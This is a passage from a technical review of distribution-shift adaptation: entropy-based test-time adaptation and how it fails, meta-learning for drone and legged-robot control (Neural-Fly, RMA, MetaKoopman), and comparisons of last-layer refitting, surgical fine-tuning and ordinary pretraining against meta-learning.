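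On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes, recalculating the statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%. Tent also reduced the error of a model trained on house numbers and used on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%. For a model trained on handwritten digits and used on house numbers, however, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Low entropy is useful evidence only if the model's confident predictions are mostly right, and most of this model's predictions were wrong before adaptation.

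### Meta-training the test-time step

Test-time training assumes that a network trained on two objectives will adapt well when updated on only one of them. *MT3* (Bartler, Bühler and colleagues, 2021) instead uses MAML to train the network directly to adapt well. In the inner loop, the model takes one gradient step to make its internal representations of two altered copies of an image more alike. The outer loop uses the true labels to measure how well the adapted model classifies. To imitate distribution shift, each training task applies one random combination of blur, brightness, noise and flipping to a small batch of images, so the method doesn't need recorded groups.

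Bartler and colleagues compared this with joint training on the same two losses and the same alterations.

| Accuracy on corrupted images | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, joint training | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C, MT3 | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C, joint training | 39.4% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C, MT3 | 39.3% | 40.3% |

Adaptation helped only the meta-trained model, which is good evidence that the ability to adapt has to be trained, at least with this loss. But the practical gain is smaller than the 4.2 points that adaptation adds on CIFAR-10-C, because the meta-trained model is less accurate than the jointly trained model before it adapts. Compared with a jointly trained model that never adapts, MT3 gains 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.9 on CIFAR-100-C, and it needs a gradient step on every image.

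Its 6.6-point lead over Sun and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10-C also shouldn't be credited to meta-training alone. Joint training with the new loss and stronger alterations had already gained 5 of those points, and two of the test corruptions, Gaussian noise and brightness, resembled alterations used in training.

### Meta-training for robustness alone

Meta-learning can also prepare a model for new conditions without any adaptation in use. *Learning to Generalize* (2017) introduced such a method, MLDG, for data from several known domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. At each training step, as *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) describes it, MLDG picks one domain at random to act as a virtual test domain. It takes a trial step on the others and checks whether that step also helps on the one left out. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*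 (2023), which deals with predicting adverse events in intensive care, gives the loss as

$$L_{\text{MLDG}}(\theta)=L_S(\theta)+\beta\,L_V\bigl(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_S(\theta)\bigr)$$

where S stands for the remaining domains, V for the virtual test domain, α for the size of the trial step and β for the weight of the check. *Domain Generalization with Pseudo-Domain Label for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021) expands the second term for small steps, which gives

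$$L_{\text{MLDG}}\approx L_S+\beta L_V-\alpha\beta\,\nabla L_S\cdot\nabla L_V$$

The last term rewards agreement between gradients from different domains. MLDG therefore favours updates that help in several known domains at once, which may also help in an unknown one. Test-time training depends on a similar agreement between the gradients of two tasks.

An MLDG model stays fixed after training, and Gholamzadeh Khoee and colleagues stress that it uses no examples from the new domain. It can therefore work from the first photograph onward, and no update can damage it during use. But it applies one rule everywhere, so it can't classify the same shape as "2" for one writer and "a" for another.

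### How unlabelled adaptation fails

A model that adapts without labels can become more confident while becoming less accurate. Suppose a flood detector classifies ten photographs, nine dry and one flooded. It gives each dry photograph a score of 1 and the flooded one a score of −1, where a positive score means "dry". All ten predictions are correct, each with 73% confidence. Entropy minimisation then adjusts a single offset added to every score.

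Each photograph shifts the offset in the direction that makes its own prediction more certain, so nine raise it and one lowers it. With a step size of 1, the offset passes 1 at the sixth step, and the model misclassifies the flooded photograph as "dry". Confidence in the nine dry photographs has risen to 89%, so the entropy loss has fallen even though accuracy has dropped from 100% to 90%. The offset also carries over to the next batch, where it will cause the model to misclassify similar flooded photographs. If the batch had contained five photographs of each kind, their effects on the offset would have cancelled out.

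This is how a model can collapse to one class. Wang and colleagues point out that the extreme case is a batch of one, where the single prediction reaches zero entropy by giving all its probability to the class that is already most likely. They guard against this by optimising shared parameters over whole batches. Small batches also make the recalculated normalization statistics unreliable, which is why Sun and colleagues avoided batch normalization.

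In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran recent methods 100 times on foggy ImageNet-C images that arrived one at a time. Some methods collapsed in up to two thirds of the runs. Their own method never collapsed. It pulls features towards fixed targets derived from the original model and resets when it detects collapse. They had an interest in showing that rival methods were weak, but the result agrees with the theory.

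Larger batches don't solve the problem if one class dominates for a long time. A drone following a river may photograph water for ten minutes, then houses for another ten. *ADVMEM* (2025) tested RoTTA, a method designed for such streams, on video objects whose classes arrived in bursts. RoTTA performed 28% worse than on a well-mixed stream. The paper suggests that this is because RoTTA's memory of past examples starts empty, so it holds nothing from classes that appear late. Long imbalances let prediction biases accumulate, so *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses even harsher test streams, in which common classes outnumber rare ones by a factor of 25 to 250.

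Mixed conditions cause a different failure. If half the images in a batch are foggy and half are clear, their combined statistics may suit neither. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) warns that adapting to shifted inputs can also severely degrade predictions on ordinary ones, which matters for a drone that flies back out of the fog.

The same work proposed EATA, which skips inputs with high entropy because uncertain predictions are more often wrong. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), later methods adopted this filter, and one of them, SAR, also favours parameters where small changes have little effect on entropy. A filter removes some bad updates but doesn't correct an imbalance. In the flood example, all ten photographs have the same entropy, so no threshold would have protected the flooded one. A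 filter also lets through errors made with high confidence, including any that an attacker causes with manipulated images.

Another option is to adapt without changing the deployed model's parameters. BETA, the method in *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), does this. It had an average accuracy of 61.8% on ImageNet-C with heavily skewed classes, and it reached 61.5% when 15 types of corruption followed one another without a reset.

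### Tests under natural shifts and by other groups

Most of these results come from artificial corruptions and from researchers testing their own methods. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, tested existing methods on natural differences between collections of faces, such as who appears in them and how people labelled the expressions. Adaptation improved performance by up to 11.34%, but no method was best everywhere. Entropy minimisation did best on clean target data, adjusting class prototypes did best when the datasets differed most, and matching the new data's features to the original model's did best when the new data were noisier than the training data. A team that doesn't know which shift to expect therefore can't choose a method by its published score alone.

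The outside evidence on ARM is older and comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who ran ARM-CML on DomainBed, a suite of tests with only three to six groups each. Zhang and colleagues report that ARM-CML clearly beat the other methods on coloured digits, where the link between colour and label changes from group to group. Over the whole suite, they report, ordinary training was competitive with the best specialised methods. They attribute the overall result to labels that depend on the inputs in much the same way in every group, which leaves little for adaptation to learn. That explanation fits ARM's central assumption, but it comes from the method's developers.

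The order of the test data also limits how far published scores apply to a team's own data. Sun and colleagues shuffled the test images before running their online version, and Wang and colleagues shuffled theirs too, so neither result covers a long run of similar images, such as those from a drone that photographs a river for ten minutes. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) separates four kinds of data stream by whether the conditions drift and whether the classes are skewed, and treats streams with both as the most realistic. A team with labelled recordings of past flights can replay them in their original order, at the batch size it will use, and compare the adapted model with the unadapted one for each class.

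## Adapting the control of drones and robots in real time

The controller that keeps a drone on course gets feedback on its predictions many times a second, while a flood classifier on the same drone rarely does. The controller predicts how the drone will move in response to a command, and a moment later the sensors measure how it moved. The difference is a training signal that requires no human labelling. It also directly measures the error in the controller's predictions, whereas the entropy of a prediction is only indirectly related to accuracy.

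The drawback is that the machine can learn about new conditions only once it is in them and making errors, so it has to finish adapting before those errors do damage.

### How Neural-Fly works

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, built a drone controller that learns most of its aerodynamics beforehand and adjusts only a few numbers in flight. It splits the force that the standard flight equations leave out into two parts:

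$$f(x,w)\approx\phi(x)\,a(w)$$

Here x is the state of the drone and w is the wind. The network φ takes 11 inputs (velocity, orientation and the four motor commands) and computes four features. Each of the three force components is a weighted sum of these features, so the wind-dependent part a has only 12 coefficients.

For training data, the drone flew random paths for two minutes in each of six constant winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s. These 12 minutes gave 36,000 measurements. The label for each one was the leftover force, which the researchers calculated from the drone's acceleration. One round of meta-training has four steps:

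1. Pick one of the six winds and draw two separate batches from its flight.
2. Fit the coefficients to the first batch by least squares, which has an exact solution.
3. Predict the forces in the second batch with those coefficients, and adjust φ to reduce the error.
4. Train another network to guess the wind from the features, and penalise φ when the guesses are good.

The last step makes it harder for φ to memorise the training winds. Without it, φ could recognise them from the drone's tilt, because a drone leans into the wind. Training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

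In flight, φ stays fixed and the coefficients change continuously:

$$\dot{\hat a}=-\lambda\hat a-P\phi^\top R^{-1}(\phi\hat a-y)+P\phi^\top s$$

The first term pulls the coefficients back towards zero, so they can't drift indefinitely. The second corrects the difference between the predicted force and the measured force y. The third responds to s, which combines the drone's position and velocity errors. R reflects how noisy the measurements are, and P makes uncertain coefficients change faster. The calculation takes 10 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, which fits within the control loop's 20-millisecond cycle.

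### Flying in winds stronger than those in training

O'Connell and colleagues then flew the drone in a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives its average distance from the intended path in centimetres. The last three columns cover conditions outside the training data, which contained no wind above 6.1 m/s and no varying wind.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
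|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

L1 adaptive control and INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamics inversion) are established methods that estimate the disturbing force directly, without learned features. The version of Neural-Fly without learned features does the same but keeps Neural-Fly's update rule, so comparing it with the full version shows how much meta-learning adds. Fast adaptation alone reduced the error by 4 to 16 cm compared with conventional feedback, and the learned features reduced it by another 2 to 5 cm. The features helped most in the varying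 wind, where a direct estimate of the force lags behind the true one.

Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every test, but between still air and 12.1 m/s its error rose by 5.8 cm and INDI's by only 3.8 cm, so its lead over INDI shrank from 54% to 14%. INDI therefore degraded more gracefully by Dymond's definition, which is based on the drop in performance. If both errors kept rising as they did between 8.5 and 12.1 m/s, INDI would match Neural-Fly at about 15 m/s. This is a rough extrapolation, and the tunnel's fans couldn't go above 12.1 m/s to test it.

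The comparison also applies only to ordinary hardware. All the controllers ran at 50 cycles a second, whereas the original version of INDI runs at 500 and uses optical sensors on the motors.

The learned features transferred well between aircraft. Features from a drone about half as heavy increased the error by only 0.5 to 1.1 cm.

### What the stability guarantee covers

O'Connell and colleagues proved that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is below a limit:

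$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\|\tilde q\|\le\sup_t\Bigl[C_1\|d\|+C_2\|\epsilon\|+C_3\bigl(\lambda\|a\|+\|\dot a\|\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In this formula, d is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, ε is the measurement noise, and ȧ is how fast the ideal coefficients change. The three constants depend on the learned features and the controller's settings.

An unfamiliar wind can increase d, which raises the limit on the error. The theorem therefore rules out unbounded growth, but the error can still be large. If the limit were 60 cm, for example, an error of 50 cm would be within it, but the drone would hit the gates used in another test, which left a clearance of about 10 cm.

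Noise visibly affected the results outdoors, where the drone located itself by GPS instead of the laboratory's cameras. The average error was 7.5 cm in winds of up to 4.9 m/s, about twice the error in the tunnel at 4.2 m/s.

The proof also assumes that the motors can produce whatever force the controller commands. O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near the motors' limits needs further research.

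### Rapid motor adaptation for a walking robot

A walking robot can't safely spend minutes collecting data on new ground because it may fall. In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) therefore used simulation to train both walking and adaptation for the A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12 kg.

The simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the conditions, including the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder compresses them into eight, which a walking controller learns to use by trial and error. The real robot can't measure the conditions, so an adaptation module estimates the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. A leg may move less than commanded because of a heavy load or a weak motor, but the module doesn't have to distinguish the two if both require the same response.

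Training the module is ordinary supervised learning, since the simulator supplies the correct eight numbers. Kumar and colleagues let the untrained module guide the simulated robot from the start, so the training data included bad walking as well as good. On the real robot, the eight estimates change about ten times a second, while the network parameters stay fixed.

In simulation, the training conditions included friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, loads of up to 6 kg and motors within 10% of normal strength. The test ranges were somewhat wider, with friction from 0.04 to 6.0, loads of up to 7 kg and motor strength from 88% to 122%. Conditions also changed more often during a test than in training.

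| Controller | Successful simulated runs |
|---|---|
| Walking controller given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Single robust controller, no adaptation | 62.4% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |

With the module, the controller gained about four fifths of the benefit of knowing the true conditions. When the module was removed, the controller did worse than one trained to handle all conditions without one. Models trained with MAML have a similar weakness before they adapt, so a team that uses either method needs to know what happens if adaptation fails.

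The real robot also faced terrain that the simulator had not included, such as sinking sand, mud, soft foam, tall grass and stairs. It crossed the sand, mud and grass without falling, and succeeded in 70% of attempts to descend stairs on a hiking trail and 80% of attempts to cross a pile of pebbles. Kumar and colleagues report a high success rate with loads of up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training. With the module switched off, the robot failed fairly gracefully under loads above 8 kg, as it stopped moving but rarely fell.

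These percentages come from few trials. The indoor tests had five per condition, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of only 55%.

Most failures came from sudden events, such as a drop on the stairs or rocks that blocked several legs at once. The robot has no camera, so it detects a step only by falling off it, and half a second of evidence then comes too late to prevent a failure. Kumar and colleagues propose adding vision.

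### Learning a model of a damaged robot

In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) meta-trained a network to predict a robot's next state from its current state and action. The robot uses those predictions to choose its actions. One version, GrBAL, adapts the network with MAML's gradient step, while another, ReBAL, uses a network with an internal memory.

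Their main change was to treat any short stretch of movement as a task, instead of dividing the data into named conditions. The last M time steps are the support set and the next K are the query set. With this definition, nobody has to record when a leg failed or the ground changed.

The method requires conditions to stay the same throughout each stretch. Just after a leg breaks, most of the support set still comes from steps taken with a working leg, so the adapted model is partly out of date. Nagabandi and colleagues argue that this seldom matters because a stretch lasts less than a second.

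"Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning" tested simulated robots with failed legs and joints, on slopes and on floating platforms. It also tested GrBAL on a small, real legged robot, which adapted to a missing leg, new terrain, slopes, errors in its estimated position and pulling a load. Training used the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of real experience, about a tenth of what methods without a predictive model need for a single task.

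A later test by another group was less favourable to GrBAL. Selim, Bhat and Johansson (2026), in *MetaKoopman*, trained models on a simulated four-legged robot with one of six joints disabled, then tested them with any of its eight joints disabled. GrBAL's prediction error was 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.26 for an ensemble of ordinary networks that didn't adapt. The ensemble had many more parameters, and Selim and colleagues were comparing GrBAL with their own method. Still, adapting to recent data didn't guarantee an advantage over a larger fixed model.

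### MetaKoopman and uncertainty about the road

MetaKoopman, Selim and colleagues' own method, tracks its uncertainty as it adapts. It is one of the Koopman models, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, which replace a machine's state with a longer list of computed features. The aim is to find features whose values at the next time step can be predicted by multiplying the current ones by a single matrix K, even if the original motion is nonlinear. MetaKoopman computes its features from the last 16 time steps, then updates its estimate of K.

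Meta-training supplies a prior, which is a best guess for K together with a measure of how strongly to trust it. The update then combines the prior with recent data by an exact formula. For a single number k, it is

$$\hat k=\frac{\sum_i x_iz_i+mv}{\sum_i z_i^2+v}$$

where m is the prior guess and v is its weight. Suppose k is the deceleration of a truck under full braking, so that z is always 1 and x is the measured deceleration. The prior expects 6 m/s² and counts as much as four measurements, but the truck is on ice and slows by only 1 m/s². After four measurements the estimate is 3.5, and after 16 it is 2.0.

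That estimate is much closer to the truth but still dangerous. At 15 m/s, the predicted stopping distance would be 56 metres, but the truck would need 113. A weaker prior adapts faster, and with half the weight the estimate after 16 measurements would be 1.6. For this reason, MetaKoopman learns a single number during meta-training that adjusts the strength of the prior. On data from a real truck, this adjustment reduced the prediction error from 0.084 to 0.059.

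The Bayesian treatment adds a range around each prediction. The range widens for combinations of state and action that the data hardly cover, and when recent measurements contradict the prior. In the braking example, the formula adds nothing to the scale of the estimated noise if the truck slows as expected, but adds 80 if the truck is on ice. A planner that uses the range can then leave a larger margin, even though the central estimate is still too optimistic.

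The table shows prediction errors in five of the tests. Bayesian MAML is a version of MAML that adapts several models at once to estimate uncertainty.

| Test | Training conditions | Test conditions | MetaKoopman | Bayesian MAML | GrBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | Gravity within 10% of normal | Within 15% | 0.037 | 0.048 | 0.093 |
| Running robot | Slopes up to 10° | Up to 15° | 0.749 | 0.881 | 1.280 |
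| Walking robot | Friction from a third to 3 times normal | From a fifth to 5 times | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Four-legged robot | One of six joints disabled | Any of eight | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Real truck | Varied roads and weather | Includes snow, polished ice and split surfaces | 0.060 | 0.089 | 0.092 |

MetaKoopman also had the lowest error on a running robot whose conditions never changed, so adapting did no harm there.

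The simulated tests are milder than they look, because each test range contains the whole training range. If slopes were spread evenly, two thirds of the test runs would have been on slopes within the training range, and the average doesn't show how much worse performance was on the steeper ones. The simulated movements also came from a controller trained on the full test range. A robot meeting a steep slope for the first time would probably stumble into stranger positions than any in these data.

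Selim and colleagues compared each method's uncertainty estimates with its actual errors. On the truck data, the correlation was 0.68 for MetaKoopman, 0.58 for the ensemble and 0.56 for Bayesian MAML, so MetaKoopman is better at ranking its predictions from reliable to unreliable. But correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted ranges have the right width, because making every range ten times narrower would leave it unchanged.

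The uncertainty also covers only K and the noise, not the features. Selim and colleagues justify this by arguing that features trained on diverse conditions remain stable while the dynamics change. If a new condition made the features unsuitable, the reported range could be too narrow when it mattered most.

Selim and colleagues also drove a 37.5-ton truck and trailer on a closed winter course, with a safety driver on board. MetaKoopman adjusted the braking on polished ice so that the truck stopped at a marker, while models that didn't adapt overshot it. In another test, a virtual obstacle appeared on a snowy road, too close for the truck to stop in time. MetaKoopman's planner changed lanes, while the models without adaptation tried to brake. Selim and colleagues don't report the number of runs or the stopping distances, so these tests show that the method can work on a real truck but not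 how reliably.

### Why control is a favourable case

In all these systems, a few physical quantities account for most of the change. Neural-Fly adjusts 12 coefficients and RMA estimates eight numbers. MetaKoopman's matrix is much larger, and 16 time steps can't determine all of it, so the learned prior supplies the rest. Differences in how floods look from city to city can't be described so compactly.

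This also explains how Neural-Fly could manage with six training tasks, even though Dymond claims that meta-learning needs large amounts of data. The six winds differed only in speed, and six speeds are enough to cover that range well. If a team also wanted six levels each of payload, air temperature and propeller wear, the full set of combinations would contain 1,296 tasks and take about 43 hours to fly at two minutes each.

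RMA varied far more quantities, and its walking controller needed 1.2 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 139 days of walking. Dymond's limit would lead us to expect such a large amount of data. Simulation and training still took only about a day on one desktop computer, because a simulator for rigid bodies already existed.

The results on unfamiliar conditions fit the weak reading of his other limit. Neural-Fly had not been trained in a 12 m/s wind, but it had learned how wind of various speeds affects a drone. RMA had not been trained on sand, but sand may have affected the robot's legs much as some mixture of friction, load and uneven ground did in training. Kumar and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

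Errors during adaptation also have to be survivable. Neural-Fly has a proven limit on its position error, as long as the motors can supply the necessary force. RMA has no such proof, but its 12 kg robot walks at about a third of a metre per second and can usually fall without hurting anyone. The truck had neither advantage and relied on a safety driver.

Adaptation can't overcome a physical limit. Once the wind pushes harder than the motors can, even a perfect estimate of its force won't keep the drone on its path. The estimate then helps only if a planner can choose another action, such as landing. The truck's planner did this when it changed lanes because the brakes could no longer stop the truck in time.

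## Choosing between meta-learning, ordinary retraining and large pretrained models

There is no time to retrain a controller that has to steady a drone within a second, but there is often time to retrain a flood classifier. A crew with an hour and some labelled photographs can update an ordinary model, without meta-learning's outer loop or training tasks gathered years in advance.

In increasing order of effort, the crew can refit the last layer, fine-tune some layers, fine-tune all of them, or retrain on the old and new data together. Changing more of the model doesn't always help, because a few labels can't determine millions of parameters.

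### Refitting the last layer

Some shifts leave a network's features useful but make the weights on them wrong. For example, if nearly all the training photographs of flooded areas show farmland and nearly all those of dry areas show towns, the model may treat fields as a sign of flooding and miss a flooded town. A link like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, is called a spurious correlation.

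Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheap remedy, deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Gather a small labelled set in which the misleading link doesn't hold. For the drone, this means equal numbers of flooded towns, dry towns, flooded fields and dry fields.
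3. Run these photographs through the network once and store the features that reach the last layer.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the stored features by logistic regression.

The balanced set is usually small compared with the number of features, so the method adds a penalty that sets many weights to zero. It also averages ten fits on different balanced subsets. Held-out photographs worked much better than reused training photographs, probably because the network already fits its training data too well.

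Experiments on the Waterbirds dataset show why retraining only a network's last layer can be enough. In 95% of the training images, the bird appears on its usual background, land or water. An ordinary network was 73.8% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. With the background removed from the test images, the same network reached 93.7% on its worst class. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too heavily on the background.

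| Test | Misleading cue | Worst group, before and after refitting | Average, before and after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour in portraits | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

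The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. Refitting therefore lowers performance by up to five points if the old mix of conditions continues, but improves it when the rare combinations become common.

Balancing the set also requires knowing what the misleading cue is. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later extension that avoids this by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the original method on realistic medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

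### Fine-tuning some or all layers

With a new camera, the earlier layers probably have to change too. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested which part of a network to change. They trained each network on a large dataset, then fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on a small labelled set from the new conditions, with the other blocks frozen. The best block depended on the shift:

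- For noise, blur and other image corruptions, it was the first block.
- For new subtypes of the same classes, such as different vegetables, it was a middle block.
- For swapped labels or a broken spurious correlation, it was the last layer.

With 1,000 labelled images from a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, tuning only the first block beat tuning the whole network by almost three points on average. Tuning the early layers helped even with one image per class.

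Two tests used natural shifts, one between hospitals whose medical images differ in lighting and the other between satellite images from different regions and years. Both started from CLIP, a large pretrained vision model.

| Layers tuned | New hospital | New satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer, which receives the image | 95.6% | 36.0% |
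| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer only | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Tuning the embedding layer gained 9.4 points on the hospital images but only 0.5 on the satellite images. Tuning the last three blocks gained 1.3 points on the hospital images and 9.4 on the satellite images. Tuning everything was never the best choice, but it gained 6.1 and 3.4 points, so it is the safer option for a team that can't tell which kind of shift it faces. The figures are averages of three runs, and some varied a lot, such as the last-layer result on satellite images, which had a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

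Lee and colleagues also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that tuning all the layers can damage what the network already knows. A network with three parameters is enough to see this happen. Its output is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

with v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. In the old data x₂ was always zero and the right answer was x₁, so the network made no errors. In the new conditions a second signal appears, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂. The only new label is for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where the answer is 1.

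If training can change only the first layer, b₂ rises to 1 and every prediction is correct. If it can also change v, gradient descent with small steps ends at b₂ = 0.79 and v = 1.27. The model then predicts the new example correctly, but the old input x₁ = 1 gives 1.27 instead of 1.

More labels reduce this risk. In the tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, first-block tuning's lead over full fine-tuning shrank as the labelled set grew. Full fine-tuning therefore suits a team with plenty of labels or several kinds of shift at once. Lee and colleagues chose learning rates and stopping points on held-out data from the new conditions, which a crew with 20 labels doesn't have. They also tried choosing layers automatically by the size of each layer's gradients relative to its parameters, which beat full fine-tuning but not the best choice by hand.

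Freezing layers can matter even more when the new data has no labels. When Lee and colleagues used an entropy-based method to adapt a network to a stream of corrupted ImageNet images, updating only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, while updating all the layers cut it to 1.8%.

### Retraining on old and new data

Adding one old example to the three-parameter problem removes the damage. If the training data also include x₁ = 1 with the answer 1, the network has to fit both inputs, which it can do by setting both v·b₁ and v·b₂ to 1. This is the main reason to retrain on old and new data together.

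Kirichenko and colleagues report the same effect in a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The new data were ImageNet photographs with their textures replaced by those of paintings. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet classes.

| Training | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
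| Restyled photographs only | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Original network, last layer refitted on both | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

Training on the new images alone lowered performance on ordinary photographs by almost 16 points, while training on both kinds of image lowered it by 1.4. Refitting only the last layer did nearly as well on the first two tests as retraining the full network, but on corrupted images it gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for full retraining. This fits the finding that adapting to corrupted images requires changes to the early layers.

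The proportion of old and new data matters when the new set is small. If a crew adds 20 photographs to 100,000 old ones, they make up 0.02% of the training data and will hardly affect the result. If half of every batch comes from the new photographs, training uses each of them 5,000 times as often as an old one, and the model may memorise them. A share between these two, chosen on held-out data, is usually better.

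Old data can also do harm under concept shift, because a model retrained on the old labels learns the outdated rule. The team should drop or relabel the affected examples.

### Ordinary pretraining against meta-learning

All these updates start from an ordinary model, which several groups since 2019 have found to match meta-learning in few-shot tests.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* that earlier comparisons had understated the ordinary baseline's accuracy by training it without data augmentation. Adding crops, flips and colour changes raised its accuracy in the 5-way 5-shot test on MiniImageNet from 54.5% to 62.5%, almost equal to MAML's 62.7%. With one example per class, it still scored lower than MAML, at 42.1% compared with 46.5%.

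They then trained on MiniImageNet and tested on a collection of bird species, with five labels per species and a deeper network. The ordinary model reached 65.6%, prototypical networks 62.0% and MAML 51.3%. But the ordinary model's new last layer was updated 100 times on the new labels, while MAML had only a few updates. MAML improved significantly when it also had 100. This agrees with the two-task example, where the amount of adaptation mattered more than the starting point once the new task was far away.

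Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) reported similar success with fine-tuning in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*. They used the result to show weaknesses in the benchmarks and didn't present fine-tuning as the solution to few-shot learning.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, merged all the training tasks into one classification problem and trained a network on it. They then froze the features and fitted a logistic regression to the few labels of each new task. The table compares this with MetaOptNet, a strong meta-learning method that used the same network design. In self-distillation, a second copy of the network learns from both the true labels and the first copy's predicted probabilities.

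| Method | MiniImageNet, 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-shot | TieredImageNet, 1-shot | TieredImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet | 62.6% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 81.6% |
| Ordinary training | 62.0% | 79.6% | 69.7% | 84.4% |
| Ordinary training with self-distillation | 64.8% | 82.1% | 71.5% | 86.0% |

On MiniImageNet, the plain version and MetaOptNet perform about equally well. The ordinary model's lead is clearer on TieredImageNet, which has 351 training classes instead of 64. Dhillon and colleagues likewise found that training on many classes gave high few-shot accuracy. A model that has learned to separate hundreds of classes probably has features that also separate five new ones.

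More recent work has identified particular conditions in which meta-learning does better than ordinary training. In the 2025 tests by Guan and colleagues, ordinary training and MAML performed equally well when the labels were correct, but MAML did better when many were wrong. Meta-learning also did better when the number of classes varied between tasks. On Omniglot tasks with 5 to 20 classes, its accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 73.0% for joint training on all the tasks. On MiniImageNet tasks with 5 to 10 classes, the figures were 41.6% and 35.9%.

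For clean labels and a large network, then, ordinary training followed by a new last layer is the sensible default.

### The Los Alamos comparison

Most of these tests varied data volume and network size too little to show when the default fails. In 2026, Myren and colleagues varied both using their earthquake signals. They compared Reptile and first-order MAML with an ordinary network trained on the pooled data of all the tasks and then fine-tuned under the same conditions. They also included a baseline in which a new network was trained from scratch on each test task.

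The networks had 389, 3,921, 24,593 or 274,017 parameters. The training tasks had 10 to 100 examples per class, and fine-tuning used 1, 5, 10 or 50. Myren and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of method and setting, 2,400 in all, and measured accuracy after each of up to 20 fine-tuning steps. Each step included up to five gradient updates for Reptile and the ordinary network, and one for first-order MAML.

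Meta-learning usually did at least as well as ordinary training during the first five fine-tuning steps. It also overfitted less, mainly with small networks and few labels. With one label per class and the 24,593-parameter network, the ordinarily trained model eventually reached a better solution on the simulated test tasks, but its accuracy then fell as fine-tuning continued.

The methods performed more similarly as the networks and the number of fine-tuning labels grew. On the simulated tasks, ordinary fine-tuning could match or beat meta-learning when the network was large and training data were plentiful. On real recordings, which differed more from the training data, meta-learning did as well as or better than ordinary fine-tuning in nearly every setting. Neither Reptile nor first-order MAML consistently outperformed the other.

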